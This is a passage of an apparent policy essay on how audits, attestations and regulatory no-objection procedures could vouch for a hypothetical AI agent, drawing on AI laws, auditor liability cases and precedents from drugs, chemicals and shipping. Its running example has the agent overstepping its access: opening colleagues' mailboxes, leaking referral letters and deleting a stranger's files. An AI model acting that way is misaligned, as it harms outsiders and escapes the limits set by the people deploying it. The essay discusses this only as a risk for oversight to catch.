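Even if V has no reason to flatter D, the effect of V's report depends on the rules its readers must follow. The hospital may ignore the report and buy another product, a judge may have to let D show it to a jury, and in some fields a regulator must accept a report of the right kind. The table sorts these effects by strength.

| Effect | What it means | Arrangements |
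|---|---|---|
| Information | Readers may use the attestation or ignore it | Outside evaluations under the White House Accord |
| Evidence | A court or regulator weighs it with everything else | Audits under California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315; external evaluations under the EU's Code of Practice |
| Rebuttable presumption | The decision-maker must treat the claim as true until someone shows otherwise | Compliance with harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act |
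| Condition of market entry | The developer can't sell without it | Certificates for higher-risk medical devices in the EU |
| Immunity | An injured person can't sue over what it covers | Federal approval of the riskiest medical devices in the US, which blocks many suits under state law |

The order is only rough, since a product may need a certificate to enter the market and its maker may still lose in court if it injures someone. Whether a developer *must* obtain an attestation is also separate from the attestation's effect. Illinois requires audits but doesn't reward a favourable result, while California leaves them optional and gives them some weight in court.

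Immunity is usually based on a public authority's review. In Riegel v Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court barred a patient's claims about the design of a medical device, relying on the federal regulator's detailed examination of the device. Immunity for M would instead be based on a report from a verifier that D had probably chosen and paid.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a class of state-designated auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria, and its procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first designations could come later. *Key Institutional Considerations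 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead describes 2028 as the deadline for the designations themselves.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and methods, and the agency must consider the applicant's technical staff and independence. An IVO may accept payment from the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but D could still give next year's work to someone else, as the plants in Gujarat could.

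Nobody has to use an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. The law also states that it is not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. So if V became an IVO and wrote favourably about M, D could advertise that a designated organisation had assessed M, but not that California had approved it.

SB 813's main legal effect is in lawsuits over harm from AI. The fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose the stranger sues D in California over her deleted files. D could point to V's audit as evidence that D took care. She could reply that V never tested M with a web browser, and the jury could still find for her.

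Read literally, the clause makes the *performance* of an audit relevant, whatever the auditor concluded. A developer that commissioned an audit and ignored its adverse findings could still cite having had one. The stranger's lawyers would then want the jury to see the findings too, since ignoring a warning is good evidence of carelessness.

The clause probably changes little, because American courts have long treated compliance with an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as decisive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs at the time had them.

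Versions of the bill from 2025 offered developers much more. They would have given a developer protection against civil suits for personal injury and property damage if a body approved under the bill had certified its model. Depending on its wording, such protection can be a presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person may overturn, or a complete defence, which she can't. Either would have given D a strong reason to seek certification and made V's mistakes worse for the stranger.

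SB 813 no longer contained the shield by the summer of 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes a seven-member commission that would write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill didn't make clear whether these standards would be advice, unofficial benchmarks or prerequisites for compliance with other laws. The enacted version drops the commission and has the agency identify criteria with the help of working groups.

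A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It requires the agency to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" AI audits, which SB 813 defines as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law. D must then use a registered auditor for any covered audit it buys, although neither law requires D to buy one.

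Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law, and may not conduct an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore go easy on it without breaking this rule, provided they wait until the audit is over to seek or accept a job there.

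### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois goes further than California by requiring audits. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting 1 January 2028.

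The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also describe the methods and any conflicts of interest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can also see the audit reports.

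The Attorney General would learn from a clean report that an auditor found D in substantial compliance with the Act. The Act mainly requires developers to write a framework for catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it, so D could adopt a modest framework, comply with the Act and still sell an unsafe agent. A break-in at one small web server would be far less severe than the catastrophes the Act addresses. The hospital could learn something from the report about how D is managed, but very little about whether M opens colleagues' mailboxes.

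An unfavourable report is more useful to the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the Act, because it identifies what to investigate. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost roughly that much at minimum, so the fine alone might not persuade a reluctant developer to pay for thorough work. But the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, and ignoring a public legal duty would also damage a company's reputation.

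Two federal proposals would require more frequent checks. Kalkar and colleagues report that under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, licensed IVOs would assess large frontier developers every six months. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for assessments twice a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a requirement closer to a condition of market entry. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argues that a qualified third party should test powerful models and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail.

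### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the president called the approach "self-policing".

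Each company promises four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks that these work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promise even if one commissioned a week of testing and the other a year of embedded review.

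If D signed the Accord, the hospital would learn that D had promised to engage an auditor and report to its own board, but not what the auditor found. If D used the promise to sell M and then broke it, D could still face some legal consequence, because American consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims about a product.

### When the EU's Code requires an outside evaluator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is also voluntary, but developers may rely on it to demonstrate that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The Act reserves that presumption for developers who follow harmonised standards, which are technical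 standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security.

Under one of two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the Code's assessment. This is meant to spare companies from repeating expensive tests on, for example, a smaller version of an assessed model. The exception relies on the developer's judgement that the two models are alike in the ways that matter.

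The other exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but can't appoint one. The developer must have started searching early, and the Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate effort. If no qualified evaluator responds to such a call, the lack of response legally excuses the developer from the commitment.

However, the lack of response doesn't count in M's favour. D must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether M's risks are acceptable. The rule treats a missing evaluation as missing evidence, which is sensible because evaluators might be fully booked, might never have seen the call, or might have stayed away because D offered poor access and demanded control over publication.

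D writes the terms of its own call, so it could make them unattractive in order to obtain the excuse. Before accepting the excuse, a regulator should ask to see the call, the list of organisations D contacted and the reasons for any refusals. If three evaluators declined because D allowed only four days of testing, D caused the shortage.

### How developers respond to adverse findings

Most outside evaluations have had no legal effect, so their influence has depended on how developers chose to respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined the public record of those responses. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings from them.

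The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Among them, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding.

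The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures don't show that developers left 86% of the hazards in place. A company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some companies may prefer silence because describing a fix could help attackers. But the hospital can't easily tell an unacknowledged fix from no fix. If it finds a year-old report that M leaks referral letters and no published reply from D, it should ask D for evidence of a repair before buying.

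### The case for a presumption

Supporters of stronger legal effects could argue that a court or regulator should presume a favourable attestation to be correct, and leave it to others to prove it wrong. This argument needs five premises:

1. V is better placed than a judge or an official to find out whether D's claim is true.
2. V has no reason to favour D.
3. V examined the same system and use that are now in dispute.
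4. Anyone with evidence that V was wrong has a fair chance to present it.
5. Developers will accept thorough checks only if a good result brings them a legal benefit.

V has a real advantage in expertise when it counts oversteps in logs, since no judge could do that for 30,000 sessions. Its advantage is much smaller when it forecasts how M will behave or assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Experts in a field without agreed methods may give different answers, and a presumption would favour whichever expert the developer had hired.

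V's independence also needs proof. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that performed and funded them. Developers performed 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and had funded some of the outside evaluators. The mapping includes only ties that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may miss others. A court would often have no basis for presuming that an outside organisation named in a system card is independent.

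It is easier to ensure that the attestation matches the dispute. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only within a stated boundary that covers the version, permitted uses, connected tools and people involved. A finding shouldn't automatically apply to another customer, workflow or jurisdiction. A court could require D to prove that the configurations match before it gives V's report any special weight.

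The chance to rebut the presumption would help the stranger little. D holds the logs, and although an American court can order D to hand them over, she would need money for lawyers and an expert to interpret them. In an ordinary negligence suit, she already has to prove that D was careless. A presumption that D took care would either repeat that burden, which would help D little, or make it heavier for the person with the least information. The presumption would matter more before a regulator, where D might otherwise have to prove that M met a requirement.

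OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators access without any legal incentive, but largely on their own terms. A legislature can simply order audits, as Illinois shows. A legal benefit that depends on a favourable report would also make lenient verifiers more valuable to developers.

The case for a presumption in favor of an attested claim is good only if the verifier made a repeatable measurement, someone other than the developer selected the verifier, a second team rechecks some of the verifier's work, and the developer proves that the configuration hasn't changed.

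A presumption based on *adverse* findings would be easier to justify. If V reported a serious hazard and D published no response within, say, 60 days, a regulator could presume that the hazard remained until D showed otherwise. D would have the evidence to rebut this, and answering a mistaken finding would usually burden D less than a mistaken clearance would harm the stranger. However, developers might invite fewer evaluators if bad findings had legal consequences, so the rule would work best where audits are compulsory.

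### Suing the verifier

Relying on V would also be safer if V were liable for careless mistakes. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups argued that AI auditors should face legal consequences for negligence and courts should be able to "evaluate and rely upon" their reports. But courts in the US and England have been reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors for financial losses.

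The leading American case is Ultramares v Touche, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the certificate, lent the importer money and lost it.

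The court held that Ultramares couldn't sue the accountants for negligence, because it wasn't their client and they hadn't prepared the audit specifically for it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could otherwise expose an auditor to claims of unknown size from an unknown number of people. But he allowed a fraud claim to go to a new trial, because an auditor who certifies something as known fact without knowing it, or without honestly believing it, can be liable even to strangers who rely on the certificate.

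The House of Lords took a similar view in Caparo v Dickman (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, and later took it over, after reading audited accounts that Caparo said showed a profit when Fidelity had made a loss. The judges held that the auditors owed no duty of care to Caparo as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's management together, not so that individuals could decide whether to buy shares. An outsider generally needs to show that the auditor knew its statement would reach them, individually or as part of an identifiable group, in connection with a particular kind of transaction in which they were likely to rely on it.

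Many American states now use a comparable test. In Bily v Arthur Young (1992), California's Supreme Court allowed people to sue an auditor for negligent misrepresentation if the auditor had intended to influence them in a particular transaction, but not merely because the auditor could have foreseen that they would read the report.

If the hospital found V's report on D's website, it would probably have no claim against V for carelessness. It would have a stronger claim if V had written the report for this hospital's purchase. Before buying, the hospital can ask V for a reliance letter, in which V agrees that the hospital may rely on the report, usually up to a stated sum. It can also have D guarantee the facts as a term of the sales contract. A disappointed buyer has less to challenge if V says only "we are not aware of anything" than if V gives a positive opinion, though V's description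 of its work could still be false.

The stranger can't use these cases, because she never relied on V's report. Courts have been more willing to help bystanders who suffer physical harm. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in a crash, whether or not the passenger had relied on the certificate. The stranger lost files but wasn't injured, so a court might treat her loss as purely financial.

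Wider liability would give V a reason to consider people like her, but it could also drive out small verifiers. Compulsory insurance or a cap on damages would reduce that danger. Under AB 1405, she will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct to California's agency. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, but none of these steps would compensate her for her files.

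## When an authority's silence lets an activity go ahead

The stranger can complain to California's agency about a verifier only after the verifier has done bad work. Some other fields use a no-objection procedure, in which an authority receives a file before an activity begins, and the activity may go ahead unless the authority objects within a fixed period. If such a procedure covered M, D might send V's statement to a state regulator, wait 30 days, and start selling if the regulator had not objected.

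How much the hospital could learn from the regulator's silence would depend on how the procedure worked. The table compares four American procedures, including the one for new chemicals as it was before Congress changed the law in 2016.

| | Who can object | What they receive | Time | What silence permits | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The trial plan, animal results and manufacturing details | 30 days | Giving the drug to volunteers | The FDA can halt a trial at any time |
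| Large mergers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department | A filing from both companies | 30 days, or longer if either agency asks for more information | Closing the deal | Either agency can sue later, but merged companies are hard to separate |
| "Generally recognized as safe" food ingredients | The FDA, if it knows about the ingredient | A notice, if the company chooses to send one | No waiting period | Sale, with or without a notice | The FDA can act against an unsafe ingredient once it finds out |
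| New chemicals, 1976–2016 | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | A notice with whatever safety data the company had | 90 days, which the EPA could extend to 180 | Manufacture | Possible in law, very difficult in practice |

### Clinical trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA an application, and nobody may give the drug to a volunteer until the application takes effect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), this happens 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA lets the trial start sooner or imposes a clinical hold, an order not to start or continue the trial.

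The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also impose one if the application doesn't contain enough information to judge the risk, so a company gains nothing by submitting too little. Once a hold is in place, the company can no longer proceed on the FDA's silence and has to wait until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

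One commenter on the rules wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA explained in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit reviewers with little time, and that a company may significantly change a trial once it has begun. M raises the same difficulty because D can change its tools and filters within days of a review.

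An ethics board must also approve the trial, and researchers must normally obtain each volunteer's informed consent. Some emergency research is exempt from the consent requirement because the patients may be unconscious. The FDA's silence isn't enough to let these trials start, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement for an IND* bars them from starting without the FDA's prior written authorization. The stranger's position resembles that of those patients, since nobody will ask for her consent before M goes on sale.

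### Mergers

Companies planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department. According to the U.S. Code (2017), they must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares. If either agency asks for more information, the companies generally have to wait until 30 days after supplying it. An agency that wants to block the deal has to persuade a court.

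The agencies can also end the waiting period early, but they must then publish a notice that neither "intends to take any action within such period". This is better evidence than an expired deadline, because someone at each agency has at least decided to let the deal proceed. But the notice covers only the waiting period, and under the statute an agency's failure to act doesn't prevent it from challenging the deal at any later time.

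The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 without blocking either, then sued in 2020 to undo both. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled for the company, now called Meta, because the FTC hadn't proved that Meta still held a monopoly, not because the FTC had let the deals close.

Congress made silence more final for bank acquisitions. Under a provision reproduced by OpenJurist, anyone bringing an antitrust suit over an acquisition approved by the Federal Reserve Board must file before the deal may close, which can be as little as 15 days after the approval. A suit normally suspends the approval, and the court examines the issues afresh. The deadline is strict, but it applies only after a public body has reviewed and approved the deal.

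Because merger filings are confidential, customers and rivals see little of an ordinary review. They may write to the agencies or bring their own antitrust suits, but they can't extend the waiting period.

### Food ingredients

Food additives need the FDA's approval before sale. In 1958 Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe for their intended use (GRAS substances). Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) explains that people originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour. Companies came to use it for much less familiar ones. A company can decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies and sell it without telling the FDA.

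The FDA proposed a voluntary notification procedure for food ingredients in 1997 and made it final in 2016. By March 2025 it had filed more than 1,200 notices from companies for human food. The FDA's most favorable reply is that it has "no questions" about the company's conclusion that an ingredient is safe, but it doesn't make its own finding of safety. It may also reply that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the conclusion, or stop its evaluation at the company's request. A company that expects a bad reply can therefore withdraw its notice, and the FDA has complained that some products stayed on the market after their notices were withdrawn.

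The absence of FDA objections means even less for ingredients that nobody reported to the agency. Food Ingredients First's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications as US moves to define ultra-processed foods* (2026) gives an outside estimate of about 1,000 such substances in human food as of January 2011, a figure the FDA says it can't verify. Tara flour, a plant protein, was a later example. In 2022, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil product that contained it. The FDA concluded in 2024 that the flour didn't qualify as GRAS.

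In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA to explore ending companies' ability to rely on their own unreported conclusions. The FDA published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), companies would have to send the FDA a notice before marketing most new GRAS ingredients. The FDA would have up to 45 days to check that the notice was complete, then 180 days to evaluate it, which it could extend twice by 90 days each time.

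The company could sell the ingredient throughout. The FDA acknowledges that it has no authority to require approval of GRAS substances, and its officials repeated in an October webinar that the exemption would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The proposal includes no penalty for failing to notify the FDA, which would only treat the failure as a reason to look at the ingredient sooner.

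Companies could submit a short form without safety data for ingredients already on sale, and the FDA would publish a list of those ingredients. A listing wouldn't mean that the FDA had reviewed the ingredient, but a shopper could easily think so. In November 2026 this was still a proposal, with comments open until 9 December. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) predicts a significant legal challenge if the proposal becomes final.

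### New chemicals under the 1976 Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the EPA 90 days before it began to make a new chemical. Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains that the company didn't have to provide any minimum set of safety data. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could start production. The EPA could instead require tests or restrict the chemical, and each year it did so for some chemicals.

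When data were missing, EPA staff compared the chemical with others of similar structure and used computer models, according to a U.S. Senate committee report on the later reform. Once the company reported that it had begun production, the EPA added the chemical to a national inventory. The EPA's inaction on one company's notice could therefore let other companies make or use the chemical without giving notice themselves, unless the EPA had set special conditions for new uses.

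Before 2016 the EPA reviewed some 40,000 new chemicals and took regulatory action on about 10–15% of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA*. The other 85–90% could go ahead without restriction, and most of them may well have been harmless. But the Act didn't require the EPA to review each chemical or reach a conclusion on it, which the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that supported the reform, called a critical flaw (EDF 2016). When the 90 days ran out, an outsider couldn't tell whether the EPA had judged the chemical safe or had too little evidence to object.

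Missing data could also help the company. To restrict a chemical until someone tested it, the EPA generally had to show both that it lacked information and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The second was hard to show for a chemical that nobody had studied.

Correcting a mistake later was even harder. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes the EPA's authority over chemicals already on the market as largely ineffective. To justify requiring tests, the EPA often needed the information those tests would have produced. It banned most asbestos products in 1989 after a decade of work, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that less burdensome restrictions would be inadequate. An agency needs to be more careful about letting an activity proceed by staying silent if it can't easily restrict that activity later.

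### The change of default in 2016

Congress amended the Act in June 2016. The Senate committee's report mentioned concerns that the EPA didn't have to make an affirmative finding before production began. Supporters also hoped to restore public trust. EDF (2018) collected their statements, including one in which the committee's majority promised an "affirmative finding of safety". Even Cal Dooley, the head of the chemical industry's main association, had praised the Senate bill's provisions on new chemicals as necessary for public confidence.

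The EPA must now reach one of three kinds of conclusion about each new chemical:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the EPA must restrict or ban it.
- The chemical may present such a risk, or the EPA lacks the information to tell, and the EPA must issue an order that controls the chemical in the meantime.
- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.

After a "not likely" finding, the company can start without waiting for the rest of the 90 days. JD Supra's *TSCA Reform* adds that the EPA must publish a statement of this finding, and that a lack of information is now enough for the EPA to act. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

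The change also applied to notices that the EPA was already reviewing. The agency treated these as resubmitted and restarted the review period, so staff had to reconsider earlier decisions while new notices kept arriving (EPA, 2016). Staff had to examine reasonably foreseeable uses as well as those the company intended.

Requiring the EPA to make a finding didn't guarantee a strict review. EDF's *The damage done, Part 2* (2021) reports that after policy changes in mid-2018, the EPA cleared nearly three-quarters of the new chemicals it reviewed, more than 425 of them, without any conditions. The rate under the old law was higher, at 85–90%, but the two figures cover different periods. Neither measures how many of the cleared chemicals were safe. An agency can make required findings almost as routinely as it once let deadlines pass, but its published statements at least give critics reasons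 to examine, which an expired deadline did not.

Industry has the opposite complaint. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for a coalition of chemical companies in March 2026, said the EPA had found since 2016 that the vast majority of new chemicals may present an unreasonable risk, and had restricted them. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) attributes his complaint to two phrases in the Act that he considers ambiguous. In his *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2025), Engler said the EPA would probably stop consumers from using vinegar to descale coffee makers. His account and EDF's are hard to reconcile for the years from 2018 to 2020, but the EPA tightened its policy again after a change of administration in 2021, and how strictly it applies the finding has depended heavily on who runs the agency.

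### Complaints about delay

Reviews also began to run late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. Under the old default, a company could begin once the deadline passed, although companies sometimes agreed to pause the review period.

The delays can harm safety as well as the companies' profits. Manufacturers told the GAO that delays damaged relations with customers and kept products off the market. The GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* points out that the delays could favour existing chemicals over new ones that might be safer. If a company invents a less toxic solvent and waits two years for a decision, its customers keep using the old solvent in the meantime.

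Critics of the industry blame the delays on a shortage of staff and poor applications. Bennett of PEER, a group that supports public employees, told Chemical Processing that the EPA had only 36 scientists for thousands of requests and that companies didn't give them good information. Engler denies that missing data caused the delays. If both the shortage and the ambiguity Engler describes are real, clearer wording would help staff decide faster, but the EPA would still need more scientists.

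In early 2026 Republicans in both houses of Congress published drafts that would loosen the Act. The Senate draft would narrow the uses the EPA must consider and exempt some chemicals produced in low volumes, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, supported some measures to speed up reviews but objected that some chemicals could reach the market without a formal review. She also told senators that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in a year. By mid-2026 the EPA had reduced its backlog only slightly, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

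### The case for letting silence count

Officials have a reason to delay, because they can expect blame for approving something harmful, while few people notice when a useful product arrives late. Letting an activity go ahead unless the agency objects by a deadline corrects for this, because an agency that wants to stop the activity has to say so and give reasons. The deadline also gives companies a date they can plan around.

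The default also forces an agency to set priorities. Suppose it has 20,000 staff hours a year for 1,000 applications, of which 850 are routine. If a first look takes two hours per application, 18,000 hours remain, or 120 for each of the 150 difficult cases. If the agency also has to write a finding on each routine application, at ten hours per finding, that takes nearly half of the remaining time and leaves about 63 hours for each difficult case.

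The FDA long made a similar argument against mandatory notices for food ingredients. It said that they would take too many resources to administer and that acting after a product reached the market gave enough protection. The 2026 proposal reverses that position, as National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) notes.

This argument for letting activities go ahead by default is good when a quick look can separate difficult applications from routine ones and the agency can undo its mistakes. The old procedure for chemicals met neither condition well, because an untested chemical could look harmless on a first reading and the EPA could rarely remove it once it was in use.

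The default also determines who suffers when an agency is short of staff. If an agency that must approve each activity loses a quarter of its staff, companies will wait longer and complain. Under a no-objection procedure, just as many activities start on time, but they get less scrutiny. The people exposed to the extra risk may never find out, so legislators will hear much less about the shortage.

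### When an authority's silence is informative

An authority's silence is evidence of safety only if it would probably have spoken up about a danger. That requires a named body with the right expertise to have a file on the activity. The FDA had no file on tara flour when the product containing it went on sale, so its silence then was not evidence that the product was safe. The file also has to address safety. A completed merger review is no evidence that either company's products are safe, because the agencies were looking at competition.

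The body must also have a duty to read the file. Otherwise, its silence may only mean its staff were busy. The EPA examined many chemicals under the 1976 Act, but its silence would have been better evidence if the Act had required it to examine every one.

Finally, the body needs the power to stop the activity, including when the file is incomplete. Otherwise, officials may stay silent because they can't act on their doubts. The procedure for clinical trials comes closest to meeting all these conditions, because FDA reviewers have the application, examine it within the 30 days and can hold the trial for lack of information. Even so, their silence means only that they saw no reason to stop the trial, not that the drug works.

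### Who could object to M

No authority clearly meets these conditions for M. The FDA has the expertise to examine medical software and can keep unsafe devices off the market, but in 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling, from the definition of a medical device. M handles referrals and appointments, so it would probably fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. If the hospital let M recommend doses, the FDA could have jurisdiction over it.

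Neither Illinois's audit law nor California's rules for verifiers require an official to examine M before it goes on sale. The federal centre for AI standards has relevant expertise, but it tests models by agreement with their developers and can't block a sale to a hospital.

The European Commission has more power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Developers that follow the Code of Practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. But no rule treats the office's silence after a set period as clearance. And because the reports concern systemic risks, the Commission could receive a thorough one on D's underlying model and still know nothing about M's access to an American hospital's mailboxes.

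A legislature could create a better procedure from parts of the existing ones. D would send a named office V's full report and a description of M's exact configuration. The office would have to read them within, say, 30 days and could delay the sale if information was missing. If it had no objection, it would confirm in a published notice that it had read the file and describe what it had considered, as the merger agencies partly do when they end a waiting period early. If D added a tool such as a web browser, it would need a new notice. For uses in which M could do irreversible damage to outsiders, D would have to wait for written approval, as researchers do when patients can't consent.

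Until such a procedure exists, D can truthfully tell the hospital that it sent V's statement to the state regulator and received no objection. The hospital should ask D which official was responsible for reading the statement and what that official could have done about it.

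## When silence binds the people or states affected

In the procedures for drugs, mergers and chemicals, an official stayed silent and other people bore the risk. Some rules go further and treat the affected party's own silence as acceptance. Under such a rule of deemed acceptance, D could write to everyone whose computers M might reach, wait 30 days, and treat anyone who hadn't replied as having agreed. Shipping law, class actions, bankruptcy and some blockchains all have rules roughly like this, but their protections for those who stay silent are very different.

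### Amending the rules for ships

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for merchant ships. Its technical rules, such as those on lifeboats and fire doors, need frequent updating. Under early shipping conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had accepted it. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, explains that an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the treaty itself had needed to enter into force. Governments agreed several sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, but none had taken effect by the time they replaced the treaty in 1974. Even a government with no objection to a new lifeboat rule could take years to accept it.

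The 1974 version reversed the default, so an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first, according to UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention*. A committee of the contracting governments adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Under the treaty text on i-law, governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than one-third of the governments object, or if the objecting governments' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage (a measure of ships' volume).

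With about 165 contracting governments, an amendment would need 110 acceptances to pass under the old rule, while under the new one it takes 56 objections to block it. The tonnage rule gives a few states much more power than the rest. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register well over a third of the world's tonnage, so they could block an amendment with the help of a few others.

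A government that objects alone can't stop an amendment, but the amendment doesn't bind it while its objection stands. A government that stayed silent has to comply, and can get out of the rule later only by persuading the others to amend it again or by leaving the treaty. Silence can count as acceptance of changes to rules on matters such as lifeboats, but changes to the treaty's main articles, which contain the governments' basic obligations, need express acceptance.

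Some governments probably stay silent because nobody in the ministry has read the amendment. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because each government accepted the procedure when it joined and could send delegates to the committee, and most of those voting must have supported the amendment. Sailors and passengers have no vote, but their governments are supposed to represent them.

### Class actions

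In a US class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If they settle for money, each class member normally gives up her own claim unless she opts out by a deadline.

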